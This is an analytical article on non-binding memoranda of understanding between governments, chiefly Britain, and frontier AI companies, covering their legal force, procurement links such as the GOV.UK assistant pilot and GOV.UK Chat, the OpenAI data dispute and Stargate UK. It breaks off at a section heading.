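# Memoranda of understanding between governments and frontier AI companies

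## What these memoranda are and what force they have

A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a written statement of what two parties intend to do together, and usually neither party can enforce it in court. Since February 2025, several governments have signed MoUs with frontier AI companies, whose general-purpose AI models are among the most capable. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) have each signed at least one. So has Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer that sells mostly to businesses and governments.

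The memoranda are short and tentatively worded. The earliest British one, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), is about 400 words long. In it, the two sides agree to explore AI tools for public services, continue research on the risks of AI systems, and look at further areas such as supply chains and start-ups. Later memoranda cover similar topics, and some add data centres, education or defence.

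The table lists the main agreements up to October 2026. The Canadian date comes from the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). The Singaporean dates come from two releases by the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026) and *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026), and from Koh's Straits Times report, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (2026).

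| Signed or published | Government | Company | Signatory for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2025 | United Kingdom | Anthropic | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) |
| 16 June 2025 | United Kingdom | Cohere | DSIT |
| 21 July 2025 | United Kingdom | OpenAI | DSIT |
| 19 August 2025 | Canada | Cohere | The ministers for AI and for procurement |
| 11 December 2025 | United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | DSIT |
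| 1 April 2026 | Australia | Anthropic | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
| 20 May 2026 | Singapore | OpenAI | MDDI |
| 20 May 2026 | Singapore | Google | MDDI |
| 14 October 2026 | Singapore | Anthropic | MDDI |

The list is incomplete. OpenAI has dealt with other states through its own programme, and American agencies have separate agreements with the same companies. Britain also signed a memorandum with the chip maker NVIDIA (UK government, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI*, 2025), which ministers count among their AI memoranda.

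### How an MoU differs from its neighbours

Under a procurement contract, a public body buys a specified product or service for a price, and either side can sue if the other fails to perform. An MoU has no price or specification. Anthropic signed an MoU with Britain in February 2025, and DSIT later selected the company to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, work that may or may not have been paid. Anthropic described the selection as building on the memorandum, though the two steps are legally distinct.

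The British memoranda involve no grants, meaning public money that a recipient must spend on agreed terms. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in DSIT, told Parliament in September 2025 that the OpenAI memorandum did not commit the government to any spending or give the company access to public data. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, includes his answer in *OpenAI* (2025). In Singapore, OpenAI itself committed money, which MDDI put at more than S$300 million.

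Voluntary safety pledges are closer to MoUs. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies adopted a common set of commitments on managing severe risks from their models. Such pledges concern the company's own conduct and have the same wording for every signatory, whereas each government negotiates its own bilateral MoUs, which are mostly about cooperation. Enforcement is equally weak for both. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records an MP asking how the government would make companies honour the Seoul commitments. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected signatories to honour them and that officials were in discussion with the developers.

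Treaties are agreements between states under international law, so a company cannot be a party to one. British ministers must also lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them, which they don't have to do for an MoU. States also sign non-binding memoranda with each other, which is one source of confusion about the term. For example, the UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* is an MoU that "signals our joint intent" to collaborate. A document's title is therefore a poor guide to its force, and readers have to check the wording.

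### What "not legally binding" does in English law

English courts will enforce an agreement as a contract only if the parties intended to create legal relations. They judge that intention objectively, from what the parties wrote and did. In agreements between businesses, they presume the intention existed unless the party denying it shows otherwise, which clear wording is normally enough to do.

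The classic case is *Rose and Frank v Crompton*, which the House of Lords decided in 1924. Three firms in the carbon paper trade had written into their arrangement that it was not a formal or legal agreement and that no court should have jurisdiction over it. The Lords therefore refused to enforce the arrangement as a whole, but held that individual orders became binding contracts once one firm had placed them and the other had accepted. By the same reasoning, a memorandum between a government and an AI company binds neither of them, but a contract they later sign for a particular piece of work does.

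The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) ends with the standard wording, "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The Anthropic memorandum and the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) use the same words. Even without them, a court would have little to enforce, because English judges refuse to enforce terms that are too uncertain, and a promise that collaboration "may include" something is very uncertain. Public law would not help a disappointed company much either. Courts sometimes hold a public body to an expectation it has created, but they look for a clear and unqualified promise.

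The wording on procurement became more careful over time. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda end with the slightly garbled statement that the document "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". This presumably means that later purchases remain open, but read literally it rules out only a disadvantage to the company, not an advantage. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) covers both by stating that participation will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competitive process, and the parties disclaim any intent to create an organisational conflict of interest. It also has a term of 36 months, while the three earlier British texts have no end date.

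Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, published in full (Australian Government, 2026), goes further by ruling out preferential treatment for the company in procurement, grants "or regulatory decisions". None of the four British texts with AI developers has a similar line about regulation. The omission has no legal effect, since a non-binding document could not entitle a company to regulatory favour anyway. But critics of these agreements press hardest on this issue, and the Australian drafters evidently thought it worth addressing.

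A non-binding clause governs only what the two parties owe each other. Statutes apply to both of them regardless:

- Freedom of information. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a public authority for recorded information that it holds, subject to exemptions such as one for commercial interests. The consultancy Valliance used it to learn that DSIT had run no trials under the OpenAI memorandum in its first seven months, as UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported. Such a request reaches the department's files and not the company's own.
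- Procurement. The Procurement Act 2023 came into force on 24 February 2025, eleven days after Britain signed with Anthropic. For larger purchases a department must normally run a competition and treat suppliers alike, whether or not one of them has an MoU.
- Data protection. The UK General Data Protection Regulation governs any personal data that a department shares. The Google DeepMind text adds that the parties will process no personal data between them without a separate data sharing agreement.

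These duties constrain how the parties cooperate but do not require them to deliver anything. In March 2026 an MP asked whether the government had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan named none in his reply, but referred the MP to the published texts and gave examples of work in progress (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

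### Why both sides sign

Ministers have given fairly consistent reasons for signing memoranda under which neither side owes the other anything. Lord Vallance, then science minister, said in October 2025 that Britain wanted resilient access to the companies' models and influence over their development (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that working with international firms was critical to bringing "world leading capabilities, expertise, and infrastructure" to the country (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Investment is another reason. Asked how many memoranda were with companies headquartered in Britain, Narayan pointed instead to OpenAI's expansion in London and a planned Google DeepMind laboratory (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

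Access is probably the most valuable item on that list, and also the one a memorandum can least guarantee, because a company's statement of intent cannot override an order from its own government. In July 2026 a Singaporean MP asked how the country would keep access to frontier models after the United States ordered that foreigners be cut off from two of Anthropic's model families, Fable and Mythos. The ministry answered that such access was helpful for specific uses, including advanced research (MDDI, 2026). Singapore signed an agreement with Anthropic three months later.

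Companies sign these memoranda partly to win customers. Anthropic announced its British memorandum as a way to explore how Claude could improve people's access to government information and services. OpenAI (2025) spoke of accelerating AI adoption and helping to deliver the government's AI plan. A cabinet minister's signature also gives a young company credibility with other governments, and the meetings that follow put its staff in regular contact with policymakers. Companies do not usually list those last two benefits in their announcements, so this part is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

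Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* goes further, suggesting that regulators who depend on OpenAI's tools might be more inclined to favour the company in policy decisions. The article offers this as a plausible motive but gives no evidence that the tools have had this effect. It also calls government departments that might become customers "regulators", though in Britain departments and regulators are mostly different bodies.

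### Who does what in Britain

DSIT signed all the British memoranda. Rishi Sunak's government created it in 2023 as a policy department to promote economic growth through science and technology. In 2024, according to Penketh, of the computing institute BCS, the new Labour government moved the Government Digital Service and the Incubator for AI (i.AI), which builds AI tools for other departments, into DSIT. The department therefore both made AI policy and promoted the use of AI across government. The Cohere and Google DeepMind memoranda both name i.AI as a possible partner.

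The AI Security Institute (AISI), which sat inside DSIT, tests advanced models. It employs over a hundred technical experts (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). It has no regulatory powers, so it depends on the companies' cooperation. Its testing yields results. Narayan told Parliament in the March answer on deliverables that OpenAI and Anthropic had each fixed dozens of vulnerabilities before releasing models. In September, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) cited AISI's research on how long a cyber task can be before frontier models stop finishing it reliably. Since late 2024, that limit had been doubling about every five months. A Foreign Office minister confirmed on 3 December 2026 that AISI still tests the most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, 2026, *USA*).

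The memoranda do not account for all of this. According to *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute had worked with the company for two years before the December 2025 agreement and signed its own research MoU alongside the department's. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda also refer to existing partnerships with AISI.

Statutory regulators, which operate independently of ministers, are responsible for enforcement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection and freedom of information law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) polices competition and reviews mergers. Silicon UK's *UK Government Partners Anthropic AI To Improve Public Services* noted that the CMA cleared Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic in 2024. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. None of the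 three signed any of the memoranda in the table.

When people in this debate worry that "the regulator" has grown too close to AI companies, they often mean a policy department. The worry still applies, because Britain has no statutory regulator dedicated to frontier AI, and ministers decide whether to propose one, or to propose binding rules at all. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from frontier companies were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month Narayan (2026) told another committee chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A memorandum does not protect OpenAI from an ICO investigation, but it is much harder to observe whether it makes a minister slower to bring forward a bill.

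### Who holds the memoranda now

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, abolished DSIT that month. AI strategy, public sector adoption and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The Government Digital Service went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and science and innovation went to an enlarged business department. The UK government's fact sheet on these moves, *Machinery of Government changes*, does not mention the memoranda.

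No public record establishes which department or minister is now responsible for the memoranda. Narayan, promoted to Minister for AI, is the obvious candidate, but he works across two departments. According to the UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, his business department brief covers AI policy and AI Growth Zones (areas the government has set aside for data centres), while his Cabinet Office brief covers AISI and public sector adoption. The OpenAI memorandum covers all of these subjects, so its contents now fall under both briefs. i.AI falls under neither, because it is part of the Government Digital Service, as Dunlop pointed out in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a critique for the Institute for Government.

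The Cabinet Office seems the more likely home. It has issued Britain's most recent AI agreements with other states, including the *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) in October and a joint statement with Norway (2026) in November. This evidence is circumstantial, and it concerns agreements with states rather than companies.

The legal form may help explain the silence. When a department closes, ministers normally make an order that transfers its functions, property, rights and liabilities to a successor, but a memorandum that creates no rights or liabilities contains nothing obvious to transfer. The Google DeepMind memorandum is the clearest about continuity, because the Secretary of State signed it "on behalf of the Crown", which outlasts any department. Its 36-month term runs until about December 2028. The companies that signed the other three memoranda would have to ask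 whom to contact.

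## Britain and Anthropic

Britain's memorandum with Anthropic is the oldest of the British memoranda and has had the most visible follow-up. Peter Kyle, then secretary of state at DSIT, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it on 13 February 2025. The government already planned to seek similar agreements with other leading AI companies, according to ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*. DSIT chose Anthropic for the GOV.UK assistant within a year, so this is the best case for testing whether a memorandum leads to a contract.

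### What the two sides agreed

The memorandum's commitments get weaker as the text goes on. The UK government and Anthropic "are collaborating to explore" what advanced AI tools could do for citizens' access to government information and services online. They "will continue" the research Anthropic was already doing with AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. They intend only to explore "additional opportunities" in all other areas.

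The passage on public services also contains the closest thing to a safeguard. The government promises to prioritise responsiveness to public needs, privacy and public trust when it develops AI services, but Anthropic makes no matching promise.

The further topics are very broad. On science, the parties hope to combine Anthropic's capabilities with British research and "data assets", but they don't identify any data or say on what terms Anthropic might use it. They also want to secure "the supply chain for advanced AI", which the text does not define but which presumably means chips, energy and data centres. The clause on start-ups and universities envisages support that draws on Anthropic's own systems and tools, which is hard to distinguish from finding customers for them. By January 2026 some British start-ups were using Claude and a partnership gave students at the London School of Economics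 access to it, but Anthropic did not credit either to the memorandum.

In his March 2026 answer on deliverables, Narayan cited only two pieces of work with Anthropic, the GOV.UK assistant and AISI's testing, according to Parallel Parliament. The memorandum is firmest on these two subjects. He did not mention science, supply chains, start-ups or the Economic Index, which the memorandum also covers.

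### Reading the economy through Claude

Anthropic launched its Economic Index earlier in the week it signed the memorandum. Under the memorandum, the government would use the index for "situational awareness", meaning evidence on how AI is spreading through the economy, and that evidence would inform innovation policy.

Anthropic explained when it announced the memorandum that the Index draws on anonymised conversations on Claude.ai, the website where people chat with Claude. Software sorts the conversations by the task the user wanted help with, and matches each one to a US government catalogue of the tasks that make up different occupations. It also separates conversations in which the user handed the whole task to Claude from those in which the two worked through it together. The Index reports the results as shares of conversations, such as the share about debugging code or planning lessons.

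Those shares describe the use of one product. They don't measure employment, wages or output, and they can't show whether the user was at work or used the answer. A rise in legal drafting could come from solicitors, law students or people who can't afford a solicitor, and each would matter differently to a minister worried about legal jobs.

The sample is also unrepresentative. More than a third of the conversations in the first release concerned computing and mathematical work, which employs only a few per cent of American workers. The sample excludes conversations with ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, so if accountants switched from ChatGPT to Claude, the Index would record more accounting with AI even if they used AI no more than before. The first release also left out organisations that build Claude into their own software, and Anthropic later added only some of them.

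A government statistician can correct a skewed survey by weighting it to match a known population. With the Anthropic Economic Index, only the company knows much about who the users are, and it also chooses the categories and decides what to publish and when to stop publishing. Anthropic sells the product whose adoption the Index tracks, so it has an interest in the results. There is no evidence that it has distorted them, but the memorandum gives the government no right to audit the data.

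The Index would still be a sensible supplement to official surveys and to usage data from other developers. Official surveys mostly record whether firms use AI and take months to report, whereas the Index shows in detail what people ask for. But Anthropic publishes the aggregated data for anyone to download, so the clause may have given the government little it could not already get.

### An unpaid tender

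The government moved from the memorandum to the GOV.UK assistant through a procedure called "Scan, Pilot, Scale", in which it looks at what AI can do, tests it on a small scale, then buys it for national use. Less than six weeks after the signing, DSIT announced early talks with possible suppliers in *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (DSIT, 2025). It wanted an "agentic" system for GOV.UK, one that takes actions for the user as well as answering questions.

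DSIT explained that the Scan phase had consisted of two-way partnerships with AI vendors. It did not name the vendors, but Anthropic was presumably one of them, since the memorandum describes this kind of collaboration. For the Pilot phase, DSIT wanted companies with their own large language models. Consultancies and firms that deploy or integrate other companies' AI could take part only as partners of another bidder. Interested companies had six days' notice of a 30-minute webinar.

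DSIT published the tender, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), on 18 August 2025, with bids due by noon on 12 September. The contract was to run for a year from 1 October, with a possible extension to April 2027, and DSIT estimated its value at £0. The trade body techUK explained in *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (techUK, 2025) that the winner would work for 12 months without pay, with a "clear pathway to production deployment". DSIT would probably buy supporting work, such as security and testing, through separate paid contracts. techUK acknowledged that the unpaid terms limited who could take part.

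The price of zero also changed which procurement rules applied. In March DSIT had presented the exercise as one of the first uses of the "competitive flexible procedure", which the Procurement Act provides for larger purchases. By August it had become a "below threshold" competition, which is subject to much lighter rules. DSIT still advertised it openly and promised to judge bids on their technical merits.

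Outsiders cannot check how the procurement went, as the number of bidders, their names, their scores and the contract terms do not appear to be public. The minister Ian Murray told an MP, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, that under the Act departments publish notices naming the winning supplier for contracts above £12,000. A £0 contract falls below that threshold. In mid-March 2026, six weeks after the government had announced Anthropic's selection, DSIT's online record of the procurement still contained only the March and August notices.

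The link between the tender and Anthropic is an inference, though a strong one. Anthropic said DSIT had selected it, and mentioned the memorandum but no competition. But the project has the same purpose, first group of users and three-phase plan as the tender. Two weeks after the announcement, the government also cited the National AI Tender when a peer asked about its partnerships with AI companies on GOV.UK pilots.

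The pilot was free, but it still involved some public spending. DSIT paid Mthree, a technology staffing firm, £99,000 for cloud engineering on the "GOV.UK Agents initiative" between 27 January and 31 March 2026 (DSIT, 2026). The contract notice does not mention Anthropic, but the work began on the day the government announced the partnership and almost certainly belongs to the same project.

### The pilot and its missing results

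The assistant is meant to help people find work. Anthropic says it is designed to give personalised career advice, explain what support is available, help users find training and direct them to the right service. It remembers earlier conversations so people don't have to start again each time, and users can control what it remembers or opt out. Using the tool is "entirely optional", according to Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool*. Anthropic's engineers work alongside staff of the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, so that GDS can eventually maintain the system alone.

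The pilot's timetable is puzzling. At the end of January DSIT expected pilots to begin "later this year", according to PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026). By 16 March Murray had told Parliament that GDS was running the pilot and that it would be "concluding soon" (Parallel Parliament). Unless GDS had started before the announcement, it tested the assistant for about seven weeks at most, under a contract meant to last a year.

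The MP had asked about the pilot's effect on user satisfaction, call centre volumes and the accuracy of the information. Murray gave no figures and replied that the final report would consider accuracy and value. GDS does not appear to have published that report by late 2026, or to have disclosed how many people took part. The assistant is also absent from the government's progress report for the months when the pilot was running, the *Roadmap quarterly report* (UK government, 2026). This could mean that the pilot disappointed, or only that GDS was still evaluating it when its parent department ceased to exist in July.

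### GOV.UK Chat

People often confuse the assistant with GOV.UK Chat, a simpler tool that also runs on Claude but, unlike the assistant, has published results. GOV.UK Chat answers questions from government guidance and takes no action for the user. According to GDS's October 2025 transparency record, *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, the system searches a database of about 100,000 GOV.UK pages for passages related to the question. Claude writes an answer from those passages, and a language model then checks the answer before the user sees it with links to the original pages. AISI helped GDS test whether users could trick the system into misbehaving.

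*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) reports on two public pilots, the first on the web with 10,136 users and the second in the GOV.UK app with 641. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. GDS marks an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance, and many of the failures were incomplete rather than false. The system blocked all 508 attempts to make it produce inappropriate or harmful responses. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, slower than GDS wanted.

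The satisfaction figures are much weaker evidence. GDS reported that 73% of surveyed app users found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied, but it analysed only 45 responses from the app pilot, so those percentages represent 33 and 29 people. The accuracy gain is better supported, since GDS reviewed answers to 1,338 questions in the app study, but it does not isolate Claude's contribution because GDS had changed other parts of the system as well as the model. GDS credited its own data scientists along with better models. By late summer 2026, GDS's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) listed Chat as part of the app.

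Early versions of Chat ran on OpenAI's models. Answering for the government in the House of Lords, Baroness Lloyd (*Electronic Government*, 2025) listed performance, security, data protection, cost and alignment with government standards as the grounds for choosing a model. Another peer asked whether ministers had known that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books to train Claude. Lloyd replied that GDS had assessed the ethical, legal and data protection risks of the models it tested, but did not say whether anyone had known about the books.

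How Anthropic came to work on Chat is unclear. Lloyd told peers that GDS accessed Claude through an existing agreement with Amazon Web Services, the cloud company that hosts it. In the transparency record, however, GDS listed the procurement type as "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle", which is not a procedure the Procurement Act defines. Both accounts could be true if Amazon supplied the model while the "vehicle" covered the advice and engineering support that Anthropic gave GDS. No public document seems to explain the term, but it is the strongest sign in the record of a direct arrangement between GDS and Anthropic outside any open competition.

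### Did the memorandum help Anthropic win?

The memorandum's closing line on future procurement can prevent the document from affecting how bids are scored, but it does not limit what a company learns by working with a department before the department decides what to buy. Anthropic agreed in February to explore better online access to government services, and in August DSIT put a service of that kind out to tender. In between, Anthropic had ample opportunity to learn what officials wanted and to influence what they thought possible.

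The terms of the competition favoured companies like Anthropic. Few British firms have a frontier model of their own, and fewer still can lend engineers to the government for a year without charge. The pilot also gives the winner an advantage, because its staff get to know GDS's systems and users before any paid contract for the national Scale phase, which DSIT planned for 2026/27. A company could rationally do the pilot for free to improve its chances of winning that contract.

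The Procurement Act partly addresses this problem. A department that consults suppliers before a tender must take steps to prevent any of them from gaining an unfair advantage, and must exclude a supplier whose advantage it cannot remove. But those duties apply only to contracts above the threshold, so they don't cover a £0 tender.

The government's defence is based on how it runs the pilots. According to Lloyd (2026), in *Electronic Government*, pilots let it test new technology before committing significant public money. It keeps ownership of the intellectual property to prevent lock-in, its contracts contain break clauses, and it will expand a pilot only if the evaluation shows measurable benefits to users. On fair access for British firms, Narayan cited DSIT's AI Commercial Strategy, which he said helps teams choose the best way to buy AI and supports smaller companies (Parallel Parliament).

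These protections help the taxpayer more than they help a rival bidder. A break clause lets the government leave Anthropic, but it doesn't make it easier for another company to take over. Owning the assistant's code helps more, but the government does not own Claude, and engineers would have to adapt and retest the assistant before moving it to another model. The best evidence that they can do this is GOV.UK Chat, where GDS replaced OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. The assistant would probably be harder to move than GOV.UK Chat, because it takes actions and remembers its users.

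Some evidence also counts against the idea that the memorandum decided the award. By the time the tender opened, OpenAI and Cohere had also signed memoranda with DSIT, and GDS had already built versions of Chat on OpenAI's models. If either company bid, Anthropic was not the only bidder with a memorandum. Claude may simply have scored best. The published record contains no sign that officials favoured Anthropic, but it also lacks the bids and scores needed to rule out favouritism.

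The way both parties describe the award makes the suspicion harder to dismiss. Anthropic called the assistant "one of the first major outcomes" of its work with DSIT since the memorandum, and Narayan cited it in his answer on deliverables. If DSIT chose the supplier in an open competition that any qualified company could have won, the memorandum did not really deliver the assistant. More likely, the memorandum put Anthropic in a good position and the competition, however well it was run, confirmed that position.

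So far, the memorandum has led to unpaid work, and no public record shows a paid contract for the assistant. The Scale phase will be a harder test, because a national service would cost money and the full procurement rules should apply. GDS has decided to back fewer, larger AI projects, which would make each award more valuable, after finding that pilots were slow to expand and ran into procurement constraints (*What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme*, GDS, 2026). The government has also dropped its plan to publish guidance on procurement for responsible AI and will use an interactive website instead (UK government). If the government puts the national service out to tender, rivals will need to see the pilot's evaluation and technical documentation, because otherwise Anthropic will be the only bidder that knows what the pilot found.

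## Britain and OpenAI

Britain's memorandum with OpenAI has drawn more criticism than the one with Anthropic and has produced less. Peter Kyle and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it on 21 July 2025. It covers more subjects than the Anthropic memorandum, including data centres, and within two months OpenAI had announced Stargate UK, a plan to run its models on thousands of chips in Britain. OpenAI paused that plan in April 2026, a few weeks after news reports that DSIT had run no trials under the memorandum.

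### "Will" and "may"

The memorandum opens with a statement of shared vision, followed by three working sections. Each section first states what the parties "will" do, then gives a longer list of what the work "may" include.

| Subject | What the parties "will" do | What the work "may" include |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Collaborate to identify opportunities for using advanced AI models in government and business | Projects across departments in areas such as justice, defence and security, and education technology; skills workshops; public engagement |
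| Infrastructure | Work to identify potential routes to the government's existing infrastructure priorities | Exploring OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones; exploring new research facilities |
| Technical information | Collaborate to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks, and to mitigate those risks | A new information-sharing programme with AISI; joint safety research; work on safeguards |

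The commitments in the middle column require very little of the parties, who could identify opportunities quickly and never act on them. The infrastructure promise is weaker still, because OpenAI only has to help find *potential* routes to priorities that ministers had already set in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, their January 2025 strategy. The promise on technical information is the firmest because mitigating a risk means achieving a result, unlike identifying an opportunity. It also concerns the subject on which OpenAI and AISI were already working together.

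Almost all the specifics are in the right-hand column. The memorandum lists justice, defence and education only as areas that the collaboration may include. The work "may include exploring" OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones, so OpenAI could decline even to explore it without breaching the text.

Ministers described the deal in firmer language than the memorandum uses. In its press release that day, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, DSIT announced that the initiative "will also see OpenAI share more technical information" with AISI. In the memorandum, a programme for sharing such information is only a possibility. OpenAI was more careful, and said the memorandum consisted of "non-binding commitments to explore".

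The word "sovereign" appears three times in the UK government's text, which is odd in an agreement with an American company. The parties define sovereign AI modestly, as ensuring that Britain keeps driving important research and "participates actively" in developing the technology. Many campaigners for sovereign AI mean that a state should be able to run the systems it depends on without a foreign company's consent, and the memorandum would not bring that about. Kyle claimed that the partnership would give the country "agency" over how AI develops, but the text gives DSIT no say in OpenAI's decisions.

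The government was also using OpenAI's models well before July 2025. It had used them to build a chatbot that helped small businesses find advice on GOV.UK, and to run several tools in Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants that includes Consult. Any later use of OpenAI's products in Whitehall could therefore continue earlier work, so working out what the memorandum added takes some care.

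### The dispute over public data

Critics quickly noticed that the memorandum does not mention public data. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, called the agreement "very thin on detail", according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*. She wanted the government to say which public data OpenAI could use for training, and to guarantee that the data would stay in the UK under British data protection law. She also hoped the government had learned from the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers based on evidence from faulty accounting software.

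Others were harsher. Martha Dark, who runs the campaign group Foxglove, argued that the government's "treasure trove of public data" would be enormously valuable to OpenAI in training the next version of ChatGPT. Wayne Holmes, a professor at University College London who studies AI in education, called signing any memorandum with an AI company "just crazy".

DSIT replied that the partnership "does not give OpenAI access to government datasets", and that any future decision would go through the usual processes. This was accurate, because the document is non-binding and doesn't mention data. Dark was describing something that might happen later, not something the parties had agreed. But Onwurah had asked how the public would find out about later arrangements. DSIT did not tell her, and Narayan did not explain it when answering Parliament that September.

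The argument also conflated the bulk transfer of records for training, which Foxglove feared, with the exposure of data through ordinary use of a model. When an official pastes a document into a chatbot, or a tool sends a model the public's responses to a consultation, the company hosting the model has to process that text. The contract determines whether the company may keep the text or train on it. DSIT's reply dealt with bulk transfers, but ordinary use was already happening on the day Kyle and Altman signed.

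DSIT could easily have included a sentence on data in the OpenAI memorandum, as it did in the Google DeepMind memorandum five months later. Criticism of the OpenAI text may have contributed to that change, though no public document confirms it.

### No trials in seven months

In early 2026 Valliance, a consultancy that describes itself as "AI-native", sent DSIT a freedom of information request about progress under the memorandum. *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the firm asked which problems the government was prioritising, how many projects had moved past the experimental stage and when people could expect to benefit. DSIT answered that it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI", according to UKTN. Neither Lagonsin nor UKTN reported an answer about priorities or benefits.

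Valliance has a commercial interest because it sells advice on adopting AI. Its co-founder Tarek Nseir argued that businesses will hesitate to adopt AI if flagship partnerships produce nothing visible, but he offered no evidence that companies wait for the government. The central fact, however, is DSIT's own statement, and the department has little reason to understate what it has done.

The statement is narrower than the headlines suggested. It covers only DSIT, so it would not include another department's trial. It also covers only work "under the memorandum", and DSIT could decide for itself what that included, because no legal test determines what falls under a non-binding document. AISI's safety tests of OpenAI's models would not normally count as trials, nor would the use of tools that officials already used every day.

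Even so, the result is poor. DSIT signed the memorandum, whose first promise was to look for uses of AI in government. In the same seven months, DSIT ran a competition for the GOV.UK assistant and chose Anthropic, so general slowness in Whitehall doesn't fully explain the result. Not everyone will have been disappointed. UKTN noted that many supporters of a sovereign approach already disliked the government's apparent preference for large American companies, and that OpenAI's work with the US Department of War had made its role in Britain more divisive.

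### ChatGPT at the Ministry of Justice

The main evidence against the charge of inactivity comes from the Ministry of Justice. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that 2,500 of the ministry's civil servants would get ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of its chatbot for large organisations, after a pilot. Officials were to use it for routine work such as drafting, research and analysing documents.

This agreement is consistent with what DSIT told Valliance, because a different department made it and because giving a product to 2,500 people is a rollout, which goes further than a trial. It is also the sort of agreement Kyle and Altman said they wanted, since justice is the first policy area the memorandum lists.

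It is less clear that the memorandum caused it. The ministry had already piloted the tool by October and could have bought licences without DSIT's help, as departments do with other office software. If the memorandum helped, it probably did so by making officials more comfortable with a supplier that a cabinet minister had publicly endorsed. Outsiders can't measure that influence, and DSIT evidently did not count the ministry's work when it replied to Valliance.

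OpenAI also began letting British business customers store their data in the UK. That met part of Onwurah's request, but under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can still order an American company to produce data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad.

The evidence on technical information is better, but it is just as hard to credit to the memorandum. In March 2026, Narayan said that OpenAI had fixed dozens of vulnerabilities before releasing models, which shows that AISI's testing was useful. However, neither side appears to have announced the new information-sharing programme.

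### Stargate UK

The infrastructure section led to the most ambitious announcement and the most public failure. On 16 September 2025, as President Trump arrived for a state visit, OpenAI announced Stargate UK with NVIDIA and Nscale, a young British data centre company. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) describes the project as following the July memorandum and as part of OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments.

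Nscale was to provide the sites, including one at Cobalt Park near Newcastle, and NVIDIA was to supply GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI. OpenAI wrote that it "will explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time.

"Offtake" is a term from the energy and commodities trades for buying what a producer will supply. OpenAI was therefore a possible customer for computing capacity and had not promised to pay for a building. It said only that it would "explore" taking "up to" 8,000 chips, so it could take none without contradicting its announcement.

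The government again used stronger words than the company. In its press release *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*, DSIT wrote that the first phase "will see OpenAI take up to 8,000 GPUs". The release also announced an AI Growth Zone for the region with up to £30 billion of private investment. Blackstone, an American investment firm, had committed £10 billion of this to a different site at Blyth, and the government only hoped for the other £20 billion. After a freedom of information request by Spotlight on Corruption, the campaign group that published *Zoned Out*, DSIT explained that the £20 billion was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. EuropeanPowell, a pseudonymous writer who had advised on the group's research, reported that explanation in *Zoned by the Applicants* (2026).

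OpenAI presented Stargate UK as sovereign capacity for work "where jurisdiction matters", such as critical public services, finance and national security. Running the models on British soil would have helped customers whose rules forbid sending data abroad, but it would not have given Britain control of the models. OpenAI would still have owned them and could have withdrawn them, on its own initiative or on the US government's orders. An American order in 2026 cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's model families, so withdrawal on government orders is a realistic concern.

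### Why OpenAI paused

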